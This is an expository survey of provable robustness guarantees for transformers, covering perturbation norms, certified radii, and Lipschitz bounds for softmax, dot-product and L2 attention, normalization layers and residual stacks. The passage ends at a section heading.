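# What can be proved about bounded perturbations in transformers

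## What it means to prove something about a bounded perturbation

A perturbation guarantee for a neural network is a proven limit on how far its output can move when someone changes the input, the internal values or the weights by no more than a stated amount. The subject grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ from ordinary ones too little for a person to notice but get a different answer from the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces their discovery to two groups working independently, one around Battista Biggio and the other around Christian Szegedy. Szegedy's group also tried to bound how much a network can amplify a change, but the bounds were very large. Over the next decade, researchers proposed many defenses and tested them against existing attacks, only for stronger or better-tuned attacks to weaken them. Proofs are appealing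 because they also cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. The first verification method for transformers came fairly late, in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020).

### The transformer in one pass

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a learned table. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test case, each embedding has 768 numbers. The model then keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream at any depth as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

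The layers come in blocks, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The model normalizes the token vectors before each part. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square (RMS) of the numbers.

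Attention is where information passes between tokens. An attention part has several heads working in parallel. In each head, learned matrices turn every normalized token vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. The attention score of token j for token i is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ,

where dₖ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one,

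aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ),

and the head computes the weighted average Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. A further matrix maps this average back to the width of the residual stream. In a language model the sums run only over token i itself and the tokens before it. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, and the outputs of the heads in a block add up.

The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last block, the unembedding matrix converts the last token's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) gives the full formulas.

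Two of these steps look awkward to handle in a proof. The attention score multiplies a changed query by a changed key, so the same perturbation enters twice. Normalization divides by a number that the perturbation also changes. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis because it merges into the neighbouring matrices up to a variable scale, which is reasonable when the aim is to understand a circuit. A worst-case proof has to bound that scale or explicitly hold it fixed. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) explicitly holds the final normalization scale fixed when measuring what one head contributes to the logits. A bound derived for GPT-2's equations does not automatically apply to the model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), which normalizes both the input and the output of each attention and MLP part.

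### Which changes count

Every guarantee covers only a specific set of changed inputs, activations or weights, called the perturbation set.

The easiest sets to handle are geometric. One example is the ball of radius ε around the embeddings x, which contains every x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. For images the usual choice is a box, in which each pixel may change by at most ε independently of the others. A ball around embeddings is convenient because the tools of calculus apply to it, but Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *NLP Verification* that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in such a region correspond to any valid sentence.

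Sets made of actual text avoid this problem, but they get large quickly. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) gave each word of a film review a list of similar words, drawn from its eight nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, and allowed every combination of replacements. The median review had 10³¹ variants. *SAFER* (2020) also limits how many words may change, allowing at most R words to be replaced, each with a listed synonym. Whether a model is robust on an input can depend on this limit. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) tested BERT, an early transformer, on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs that a model must label as agreeing, contradicting or neutral. Only 6.42% of the tested inputs withstood every substitution of four words.

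For chatbots, the more natural worry is added text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) covers additions of at most d tokens, placed after the prompt, inserted into it as one block, or scattered through it.

A perturbation can also start inside the model. Ataei lets some of the normalized token vectors that enter an attention head vary, each in its own ball or box, while the rest stay fixed. If a token vector h in the residual stream can become h + v for any v with ‖v‖ ≤ ε, the perturbations include every vector within that bound that someone might add to steer the model. Similarly, a weight matrix W can become W + E, with ‖E‖ ≤ ε, which is one way to describe the error from rounding weights to save memory.

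"Limited size" depends on the norm, the rule for measuring a change. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squares; for a whole table of token vectors people call the same quantity the Frobenius norm. The largest token RMS takes the root mean square of the change within each token and keeps the biggest. The maximum-entry norm keeps the single biggest number. One can also just count the changed tokens, although a count ignores how far each one moved and is not strictly a norm. Here are changes to a text of 1,000 tokens with 768 numbers each:

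| Change | Frobenius | Largest token RMS | Maximum entry | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every number moves by 0.01 | 8.76 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Every number of one token moves by 0.316 | 8.76 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 1 |
| One number moves by 8.76 | 8.76 | 0.316 | 8.76 | 1 |

All of these perturbations are equally large in the Frobenius norm, but in the maximum-entry norm the last is 876 times as large as the first. That factor is the square root of the number of entries, 768,000, and it is the most that a bound can loosen when converted from one of these norms to the other.

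Which of two robustness guarantees is stronger can depend on the norm used to measure the perturbation. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) trained a small image network and proved that, for the median test image, no change of Euclidean size below 1.02 could alter the answer. The images have 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, so this guarantee covers any change to a single pixel, but a change of that size spread evenly over all the pixels moves each by only 0.036. Earlier work by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong on the same network had proved that, for more than 94% of examples, changing every pixel by up to 0.1 could not alter the answer. Those changes form a box whose corners lie at Euclidean distance 2.8, far outside the ball of radius 1.02, while the ball contains single-pixel changes far outside the box.

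Suffixes and insertions change the length of the input, so none of these norms fits them directly. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) recommends the Levenshtein distance, which is the minimum number of character replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into another.

### What the guarantee has to cover

For an input x, a model f and a perturbation set S, the general statement is

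for every δ in S: ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ B.

The bound must hold for every perturbation in the stated set. Sometimes its left side is a single number, such as the lead of one logit over another. Ataei defines a certificate for such a number as any computed r ≥ p*, where p* is the number's true worst case over the set, provided the procedure that produced r is valid for every instance. The gap r − p* is the looseness. Brau and colleagues instead use "certificate" for a radius, the size up to which no perturbation changes the answer. Both kinds of certificate hold for every member of a stated set.

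A Lipschitz bound makes B proportional to the size of the change. The name comes from Rudolf Lipschitz, a nineteenth-century mathematician in Bonn. A number L is a Lipschitz bound for f if

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖

for all u and v in some region, in stated norms, which may differ between input and output. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. It is global if the region is the whole input space and local if the region is a neighbourhood of one input. The distinction matters more for transformers than for most networks, because standard dot-product attention has no finite global constant at all.

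A failed attack is one of several results that resemble a guarantee of this form but are weaker. Jia and colleagues' median review has 10³¹ variants, and a search that tried a billion of them per second would take around 300 trillion years to finish. Real attacks search more efficiently than that, but when one fails, we learn only that this particular search found nothing.

Averages over random noise can also mislead, because they can greatly understate the effect of the worst perturbation. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of those 768,000 embedding numbers, with weights of Euclidean length one. The worst change of size ε moves the output by ε, while a change of the same size in a random direction typically moves it by about ε/876. A model can therefore do very well on noise tests even if a chosen perturbation breaks it easily. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial perturbations rarely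 turn up by chance unless they are large. Randomized smoothing also draws random noise, but uses it to build a different model that takes a majority vote over the original model's predictions on noisy inputs. Its probabilistic certificates apply to this new model, not the original.

A derivative gives a function's exact slope at one point, but the slope can be very different nearby. The function tanh(50(x − 0.2)) has a slope of about 0.0000004 at x = 0, yet by x = 0.3 it has climbed from almost −1 to almost +1. Sampling gradients at more points helps but doesn't prove a bound, because the largest gradient found is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and a proof needs an upper bound. Luo and colleagues note that CLEVER, a method that extrapolates from sampled gradients, gives estimates that are tighter than many proven bounds but are not certificates.

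A verifier is a program that checks guarantees. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a verifier as sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and as complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that returns "unknown" to every question is sound.

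Useful sound methods usually work with bounds. Let v* be the smallest lead that the predicted answer keeps over a given rival anywhere in the set. Computing v* exactly determines whether the rival can overtake, and *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) calls a method that does this sound and complete. A method that computes only a lower bound v̂ ≤ v* is sound but incomplete, because a positive v̂ proves that the rival can never overtake, while a negative v̂ leaves the question open. Jia and colleagues use an incomplete method, enclosing the vectors of each word's listed substitutes in the smallest box that contains them. The box also contains vectors that belong to no substitute, so the bound can fail to certify a model that withstands every real substitution.

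A probabilistic guarantee is weaker still, because the procedure has a small probability, fixed in advance, of certifying something false. In the smoothing studies that Casadio and colleagues tabulate, that probability ranges from 0.1% to 5%.

### From a margin to a radius

A limit on how far the scores move becomes a statement about the answer through the margin, the score of the predicted answer minus the score of its closest rival. Let F(x) be the vector of scores, number the predicted answer 1, and call the margin m. Suppose L is a Lipschitz bound for F with Euclidean norms on both sides. Then the answer cannot change for any δ with

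‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this for classifiers in general, and the argument is short. Write Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x) for the movement of the scores. After the change, the lead over any rival j is

F₁(x + δ) − Fⱼ(x + δ) = F₁(x) − Fⱼ(x) + Δ₁ − Δⱼ ≥ m − |Δ₁ − Δⱼ|.

For any two numbers, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²). Hence

|Δ₁ − Δⱼ| ≤ √2 · √(Δ₁² + Δⱼ²) ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

If √2 · L · ‖δ‖ is smaller than m, the lead over every rival stays positive, which is the claim.

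With a margin of 3 and L = 10, the certified radius is 3/(10√2), or about 0.21. A perturbation of that size can move the score vector by at most 2.12. The most damaging such change lowers the winner by 1.5 and raises one rival by 1.5, which produces an exact tie. The factor is √2 because the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the two changes combined. If each score could change by the full limit at the same time, the factor would be 2 and the radius 0.15. When another p-norm measures both the input perturbation and the score change, Luo and colleagues give the factor as 2^(1−1/p), which is 2 for the maximum-entry norm.

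The radius of 0.21 limits the total perturbation across the whole input. If the perturbation is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens of 768 numbers each, every number can change by about 0.00024.

If L is only a local bound, it must hold everywhere the perturbation can reach. If it holds up to distance r from x, the certified radius is the smaller of r and m/(√2 · L). A sharper bound holds for networks that end in a linear layer, as language models do. Let L′ be a Lipschitz bound for everything before that layer, and let wⱼ be the final layer's weight vector for answer j. The winner's lead over rival j can then shrink by at most L′ · ‖w₁ − wⱼ‖ · ‖δ‖, which is much smaller than the general bound when wⱼ is close to the winner's weight vector, w₁.

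On an image network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of 0.012, while the changes that an attack found had a median size of 0.97, about 80 times larger. They estimated three factors behind this gap. The computed L was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find anywhere, replacing the global constant with the local one would have gained only a factor of 1.13, and a further factor of 1.82 lay between the local constant and the attack. The 40 may be an overestimate, since the largest gradient found can be smaller than the true constant, but nearly all of the gap still seems to come from the computed L rather than the margin argument. In a network they had trained for small L and large margins, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15.

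### Robust, certifiable, correct

People confuse robustness, certifiability and correctness, which are different properties. A model is robust at an input, for a given ε, if no change up to size ε alters its answer. It is certifiable at that input if some program can compute a nonzero radius and prove that no change within that radius alters the answer. It is correct there if its answer is right.

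A model can be accurate but not robust. Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a network with standard weight decay on photographs of house numbers, and it classified 98.31% of the test images correctly. Under an attack of Euclidean size 1.0, its accuracy fell to 2.02%, and their method could not prove robustness within a radius of even 0.029 for half of the images.

The other two cases build on work by Brau and colleagues. Aggressive data augmentation (training on many altered copies of each example) can make a network hard to fool without providing a way to prove it. If such a network reads a smudged 7 as a 1, and keeps doing so under every small change, then at that image it is robust, uncertified and wrong. A linear classifier can always be certified, because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has a closed formula. But an input 0.001 beyond the boundary on the wrong side gets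 a valid certificate of only 0.001. The model is wrong at that input and isn't robust there at any practical ε.

A certificate can hold even when the classifier's answer is wrong. In the extreme case, a classifier gives every input the same scores, so its Lipschitz constant L is zero and every input has an infinite certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that their training method tends toward constant functions if the user sets too large a radius.

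*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* describes erase-and-check, a procedure that deletes tokens from a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. If the filter flags a harmful prompt, the procedure is guaranteed to also flag that prompt with any suffix up to the chosen length. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful prompts that the filter misses even without a suffix.

The main figure usually reported counts an input only if the model answers it correctly and no change within ε alters the answer. Brau and colleagues call the true fraction of such inputs robust accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound on this fraction because they fail to prove some robust inputs robust, and attacks give an upper bound because they fail to break some fragile inputs.

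## How far one attention or normalization layer can amplify a change

Turning a margin into a radius takes a Lipschitz bound, and a transformer needs one for every kind of layer. Multiplication by a matrix W has Lipschitz constant ‖W‖, the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) lists several common nonlinear functions used in MLPs that have a constant of 1, so they can't amplify a change. Softmax, attention and normalization are harder to bound.

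The main tool is the Jacobian, the matrix of a function's partial derivatives. Its norm at a point is the largest factor by which the function stretches a very small change there. The largest such norm over a convex region is the function's Lipschitz constant on that region.

### Softmax at most halves a change

Suppose softmax turns a list of scores into weights p₁, …, pₙ. Its Jacobian has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ everywhere else, so the absolute values in row i add up to

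pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + pᵢ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ pⱼ = 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ≤ 1/2.

If we measure changes in the scores and weights by their largest absolute entry, the norm of the softmax Jacobian is its largest absolute row sum, which is at most 1/2. The Jacobian is symmetric, so the same bound holds if we measure both changes by the sum of absolute values. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) interpolates between these two cases to extend the bound to every p-norm, including the Euclidean norm, and proves that no smaller constant works. Many earlier papers used 1, which is valid but loose, and one used 1/4, which is wrong.

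Softmax comes close to this limit in the Euclidean norm when two tokens each get almost half the weight. Nair randomly perturbed attention scores from real models on ordinary prompts and found ratios as high as 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B.

The constant of 1/2 requires measuring the changes in scores and weights with the same norm. With two equal scores, raising one by a small h and lowering the other by h moves each weight by h/2. The largest change in a score is h and the total change in the weights is also h, so the ratio is 1.

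### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

If softmax halves changes, any unlimited amplification must come from the operations around it, which multiply queries by keys and attention weights by values. Kim and colleagues prove that these operations can amplify changes without limit, and one-dimensional tokens are enough to show how.

Take a single head whose learned weights all equal 1, and a sequence of two tokens, x and t. The first token's score for itself is x² and its score for the second token is xt. Write w(x) for the weight it gives to the second token. Its output is

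f(x) = x + w(x) · (t − x), where w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(x² − xt)).

At x = 0 both scores are zero, whatever t is, so w(0) = 1/2. The slope of w there is t/4. By the product rule,

f′(0) = 1 − w(0) + w′(0) · t = 1/2 + t²/4.

For any Lipschitz bound L, some t makes this derivative larger than L, so no global bound exists. For example, with t = 100, moving x from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 50 to about 73.

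The same holds for longer sequences and wider tokens. When one token is zero, its attention weights are all equal, and the derivative of its output contains the variance of the tokens, which is unbounded. Kim and colleagues show that this rules out a global Lipschitz constant in every p-norm and for any number of heads. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't generally help, because some nonzero token then produces a zero query. Masking doesn't help either, because the calculation is unchanged when t comes first and the zero token second.

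Attention becomes more sensitive here because the tokens get larger. The sequence always has two tokens, and only t grows. Longer sequences can also make attention more sensitive, even when token size stays fixed, through a different mechanism shown below.

The unlimited slope is also confined to a very small region. The steep stretch around zero is only about 1/t wide, and the output always lies between x and t, so it can never move by more than the range of the tokens. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) proves that when almost any fixed sequence is scaled up, the local Lipschitz constant settles at or below ‖V‖√n, where V is the value matrix and n is the number of tokens. Softmax then puts all of each token's weight on a single token and stops responding to small changes. The exceptions are sequences with exact ties between the top scores, like the zero token above.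 These sequences have zero volume, but a worst-case proof has to cover them and everything near them.

### Scoring by distance instead

One remedy is to change the scores. Kim and colleagues propose L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance:

sᵢⱼ = −‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖² / √dₖ.

A token far from token i now gets an exponentially small weight. In the two-token example, the derivative at x = 0 becomes 1 − w + 2t²w(1 − w), with w = 1/(1 + exp(t²)). This derivative peaks at about 1.3, then falls toward 1 as t grows. More generally, the attention-weighted average of the squared distances from token i, measured in the units of the scores, never exceeds log n for sequences of three or more tokens.

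Queries and keys have to share the matrix W. If they use different matrices and the key matrix has full rank, one can place the other tokens so that all the distances are equal but arbitrarily large. The weights are then uniform however spread out the tokens are, so the derivative is unbounded again.

The resulting constant no longer depends on token size, but it still depends on the weights and the sequence length. For one head, the proof by Kim and colleagues gives a Euclidean bound of

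(√n / √dₖ) · (4φ + 1) · ‖W‖² · ‖V‖ · ‖O‖,

where O is the output matrix and φ solves φ · exp(φ + 1) = n − 1. The head in this formula includes an extra multiplication by WWᵀ/√dₖ, which the proof relies on. For 1,024 tokens φ is about 4.4, so with dₖ = 64 the bound is about 75 times the product of the weight norms. In the maximum-entry norm the √n disappears and the bound grows only like log n.

Kim and colleagues searched for the one-dimensional token inputs that amplify changes the most. In the maximum-entry norm, the largest amplification they found grew with n at about the same logarithmic rate as the bound. Growth was also roughly logarithmic in the Euclidean norm, so the bound's factor of √n may be unnecessary, though that search was noisier. On character-level text, sharing W slightly reduced accuracy but made training more stable. With a fixed learning rate, L2 attention trained with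 up to 18 layers, while dot-product attention failed beyond 10.

### Limiting the size of the tokens

The other remedy keeps the dot product and limits the size of the tokens. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds for standard attention need this restriction, and considers it harmless because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. A finite vocabulary guarantees a maximum token size, but the bounds grow with the square of that maximum, so its value matters a great deal.

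Suppose every token has Euclidean length at most R. Let A = KᵀQ/√dₖ, where Q and K are the query and key matrices. The attention scores depend on Q and K only through A, and each score has absolute value at most c = ‖A‖R². The bounds depend on token size mostly through c.

Castin and colleagues begin with a small change εⱼ to each token j. Output i moves for three reasons: the values change, the keys change, and token i's own query changes. With attention weights aᵢⱼ, the total movement is at most

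‖V‖ · ( Σⱼ aᵢⱼ‖εⱼ‖ + c · √(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ‖εⱼ‖²) + c · ‖εᵢ‖ ).

The factor c appears because tokens in a ball of radius R have a weighted variance of at most R². Squaring this expression, adding it up over all n outputs, and using (a + b + c)² ≤ 3(a² + b² + c²) for any three numbers gives

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(c²(n + 1) + n)

in the Frobenius norm. Castin and colleagues state this formula for masked attention. For unmasked attention their theorem has 4n + 1 in place of n + 1, although their proof arrives at n + 1 there too. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove a similar bound, ‖V‖√n(1 + 2c).

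A different argument gives a bound that does not depend on the sequence length n. If all scores lie between −c and c, no weight in an unmasked sequence can exceed e²ᶜ/n, so no single token has much influence in a long enough sequence. The bound is ‖V‖(1 + 3c)e²ᶜ. Castin and colleagues derive it by treating the sequence as a probability distribution over tokens, building on work by Borjan Geshkovski and others.

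They state the same length-free formula for masked attention, where it is slightly too small. Take two tokens and A = 0, so that each token averages everything it can attend to. Moving the first token by δ moves the first output by δ and the second by δ/2. The combined change is 1.118δ, but the formula gives only δ when ‖V‖ = 1. It fails because, under a mask, early tokens enter more averages than late ones. Hardy's inequality, a classical limit on running averages, gives a correct bound that is roughly twice as large.

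Here are the values for 1,024 tokens and ‖V‖ = 1:

| Bound | Applies to | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √3 · √(c²(4n + 1) + n) | Unmasked, as Castin and colleagues state it | 124 | 1,110 |
| √3 · √(c²(n + 1) + n) | Masked, and unmasked by the same proof | 78 | 557 |
| √n · (1 + 2c) | Unmasked, from Yudin and colleagues | 96 | 672 |
| (1 + 3c)e²ᶜ | Unmasked, any length | 30 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2(1 + 2c)e²ᶜ + c | Masked, any length, with the repair | 45 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ |

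At c = 1, the unmasked length-free bound is tighter than the square-root bounds beyond about 145 tokens. At c = 10, this happens only beyond about 7 × 10¹⁷ tokens, so in practice the square-root bounds are tighter.

The factor √n can arise when many tokens attend to the same token. Suppose nearly all the tokens put their full weight on one token. Moving that token by δ then moves nearly every output by δ, and these roughly n movements have a combined Frobenius norm of about √n · δ. The factor depends partly on the choice of norm. If we instead use the largest token RMS to measure both the input and output changes, the inequality above gives ‖V‖(1 + 2c) at any length, because every ‖εⱼ‖ is at most the largest one. For c = 10 that is 21, compared with 557 or 672 in the Frobenius norm.

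Castin and colleagues also prove lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. When V is the identity matrix and n is at most 1 + exp(2γR²), the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2. Here γ is the larger of the size of A's most negative real eigenvalue and an eighth of its largest real eigenvalue. On text in pretrained BERT and GPT-2, they found γR² between about 100 and 1,000, so the condition on n holds for any realistic sequence length, and the √n growth in the Frobenius norm is unavoidable.

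The level is much less certain. Since c is at least γR², it is typically 100 or more for these models. At c = 100 and n = 1,024, the lower bound is 16 and the best upper bound in the table is about 5,500. For large R, when n is close to exp(2γR²), the constant is at least about γR²√n/2, or (γR²/2) · exp(γR²). So both the factor R² and the exponential growth can occur, although the upper bound that does not depend on n has an exponent at least twice as large. The inputs that produce this growth have one token in one place and all the others together in another.

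These figures are for a single head. For a whole attention layer, the standard method adds up the heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix. This ignores any cancellation between heads, and Castin and colleagues leave a finer analysis to future work.

### What BERT and GPT-2 do on text

Castin and colleagues measured the local Lipschitz constant of full attention layers with 12 heads. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles into sequences of 2 to 100 tokens, ran them through BERT and GPT-2, and recorded the vectors entering a chosen attention layer. At 100 tokens, the layer's Jacobian is a 76,800 × 76,800 matrix. They estimated its norm without writing it out by using power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the layer amplifies most.

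The constant grew roughly like n^(1/4) in BERT, with and without a mask, and in a randomly initialized GPT-2. Doubling the sequence length therefore raised it by about 19%, compared with the 41% that √n growth would give.

They then tried to build inputs with a larger local constant. Gradient ascent worked poorly, so they used the arrangement from their lower bound, with one token at one point along an eigenvector of A and all the others at another. The constant now grew like √n. For BERT, these tokens were about as large as those from real text. For the random GPT-2, smaller tokens produced slower growth, so they had to use tokens of length 100, compared with a mean of 27.7 for text. The experiment shows that the theorem has the right growth rate for its own perturbation set, but it doesn't show that text can reach the worst case, because no actual sentence has to produce vectors like these.

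In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow faster than √n even on ordinary text. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed. In pretrained GPT-2, the average size of the normalized tokens changes with sequence length, which Castin and colleagues attribute to the model's learned position vectors. A plot of its sensitivity against length therefore mixes the effects of length and token size.

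None of these measurements is a certificate. Each is a slope at one input, and power iteration approaches the true norm from below.

### Bounds that use the attention weights

The bounds so far allow for the worst possible softmax behaviour. Yudin and colleagues instead use the weights the head actually computes. Let X be the table of tokens, P the matrix of attention weights, and m the largest norm of the softmax Jacobian over the rows of P. They prove that the Jacobian of the head at X has norm at most

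‖V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · m ).

If the two largest weights in a row are p₁ and p₂, the softmax norm for that row is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂). This bound is 1/2 when two tokens share all the weight equally, 0.03 when one token has 0.98 and the next has 0.01, and 0.001 when 1,024 tokens share the weight equally. Attention is therefore least sensitive to changes in the scores when it is either very concentrated or very diffuse.

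The new bound isn't always better, because ‖X‖² can be as large as nR², which makes the bound grow in proportion to n instead of √n. When attention is uniform, m is 1/n, which cancels this growth. Yudin and colleagues ran a large vision transformer on 5,000 photographs, with 196 tokens per image, and found that their bound was well below the earlier ones. Their estimate of the softmax norm was on average 3.5% too high, while 2p₁(1 − p₁), the row-sum estimate from Nair's proof, was 85% too high.

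They also trained a vision transformer with a penalty on this softmax estimate. The penalty raised its accuracy under one standard attack from 13.1% to 18.9% but lowered its ordinary accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. The improvement under attack supports the idea that the softmax term matters in practice.

A bound at X must still be extended to all inputs near X, which is harder when scores are large. If each token moves by at most ρ, each score moves by at most η = ‖A‖(2Rρ + ρ²), and the ratio of any two weights changes by a factor of at most e²ᵑ. If every token moves by 1% of R, this factor is 1.5 at c = 10, so a weight of 0.98 stays above 0.97 and the softmax norm stays below 0.06. At c = 100, which Castin and colleagues' measurements suggest is at the low end for BERT and GPT-2, the factor is 56. The weight of 0.98 could then drop below one half, so this argument can't rule out a softmax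 norm of 1/2, the worst case.

### Normalization has a steep spot of its own

In practice, normalization determines R. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs of layer normalization and RMSNorm lie on an ellipsoid that depends only on the learned parameters. If a token has d numbers, its normalized length is at most √d times the largest learned scale, plus the length of any learned shift. With 768 numbers, scales of 1 and no shift, this bound is 27.7, the same as the mean size Castin and colleagues measured in the random GPT-2. The tokens entering attention therefore stay bounded, however large the residual stream becomes. But R² is 768 in this example, so a spectral norm of only 0.13 for A gives c = 100.

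Normalization limits size by dividing by it, and this can amplify changes. Layer normalization gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30), apart from a tiny correction, so a change of fixed size has ten times the effect on the smaller token. Let s be the standard deviation of the numbers in a token, and ε a small constant, the stabilizer, that implementations add to the variance before taking the square root. Leaving aside the learned scales, *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) derives a Jacobian norm of

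1 / √(s² + ε).

Changes along the token's own direction shrink further because they mostly change the token's length, which normalization removes, but changes in other directions are multiplied by the full factor.

Without a stabilizer, this factor grows without bound as s approaches zero, so layer normalization has no global Lipschitz constant. With a stabilizer ε, *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) bounds the constant by the largest learned scale divided by √ε, which is about 316 times the largest scale when ε = 10⁻⁵. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) shows that a stabilizer also gives RMSNorm a global Lipschitz constant, and that without a stabilizer, a proof has to assume that inputs stay away from zero.

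RMSNorm can strongly amplify a change only when the token vector is near zero. Layer normalization subtracts the mean first, so it can strongly amplify a change when the vector's entries are nearly equal. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives the example of (100, 100, 100), a large vector whose entries have no spread.

The constant also depends on where ε is added and which norm is used. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) adds ε to the sum of squares instead of their average, which multiplies the bound by √d, or about 28 for 768 numbers. Kim and colleagues prove a bound for layer normalization in the maximum-entry norm, and they call this bound loose. For 768 numbers and ε = 10⁻⁵, it is about 243,000 times the largest scale, while converting the Euclidean bound to the same norm gives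 about 8,800 times.

Buehlmaier tested how much of this amplification remains in a complete block, using a small transformer with 32 numbers per token that applies the same block repeatedly. Shrinking the input to the normalization layers by factors down to 0.003 raised the block's local Lipschitz constant from 0.24 to 981, which it reached at a token spread of about 0.004. Throughout, the constant multiplied by the smallest token spread stayed between 2.2 and 4.2, so the constant was roughly inversely proportional to the spread, as the formula predicts. The model adds the original input back in at every repetition. When Buehlmaier left that input at its normal size, the spread couldn't fall below about 0.8 and the constant levelled off near 4.

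A proof for one particular input can usually avoid the factor of 316. If a token moves by at most δ in Euclidean length, its standard deviation changes by at most δ/√d. As long as δ is smaller than s√d, the Lipschitz constant of layer normalization over the whole ball around that token is at most

(largest learned scale) / (s − δ/√d).

For a token with 768 numbers, δ = 1 and a learned scale of 1, the bound is 1.04 when s = 1 and about 16 when s = 0.1. If s is below 0.036, a change of size δ can make all the token's numbers equal, and the only remaining bound is the stabilizer's limit of 316.

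## How a change grows or shrinks through many residual layers

A transformer applies its layers one after another, so each layer receives a change that the earlier layers have already enlarged or reduced. If f has Lipschitz bound L₁ and g has Lipschitz bound L₂, then

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L₂‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖u − v‖,

so the bounds multiply. Transformers also add each layer's input back to its output. Write such a residual layer as x + F(x), where F is normalization followed by attention or an MLP. If F has Lipschitz bound L, the triangle inequality gives

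‖u + F(u) − v − F(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ + ‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖u − v‖.

A stack of N residual layers therefore has the Lipschitz bound (1 + L₁)(1 + L₂) ⋯ (1 + L_N), provided the layers' bounds all use the same norm.

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and so 24 residual additions. Here is the product if every layer has the same bound:

| Bound for each F | Product over 24 layers |
|---|---|
| 1/24 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 |
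| 1 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10²⁴ |

With a bound of 1, the product is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. A margin of 3 would then give a certified radius of about 0.00000013, ignoring the final normalization and the unembedding. The first row shows that depth alone does not make the product large, because the product stays below e if the individual bounds shrink like 1/N. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) applies the same rule, layer by layer, to transformers with rescaled residual connections.

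The bounds for attention hold only for tokens of limited size, so *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) requires each layer's outputs to stay in a region where the next layer's bound is valid. In an ordinary transformer, the normalization inside F limits the size of the tokens that reach attention. This makes the product valid, but each L then also includes the amplification from normalization.

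### Why the product is loose

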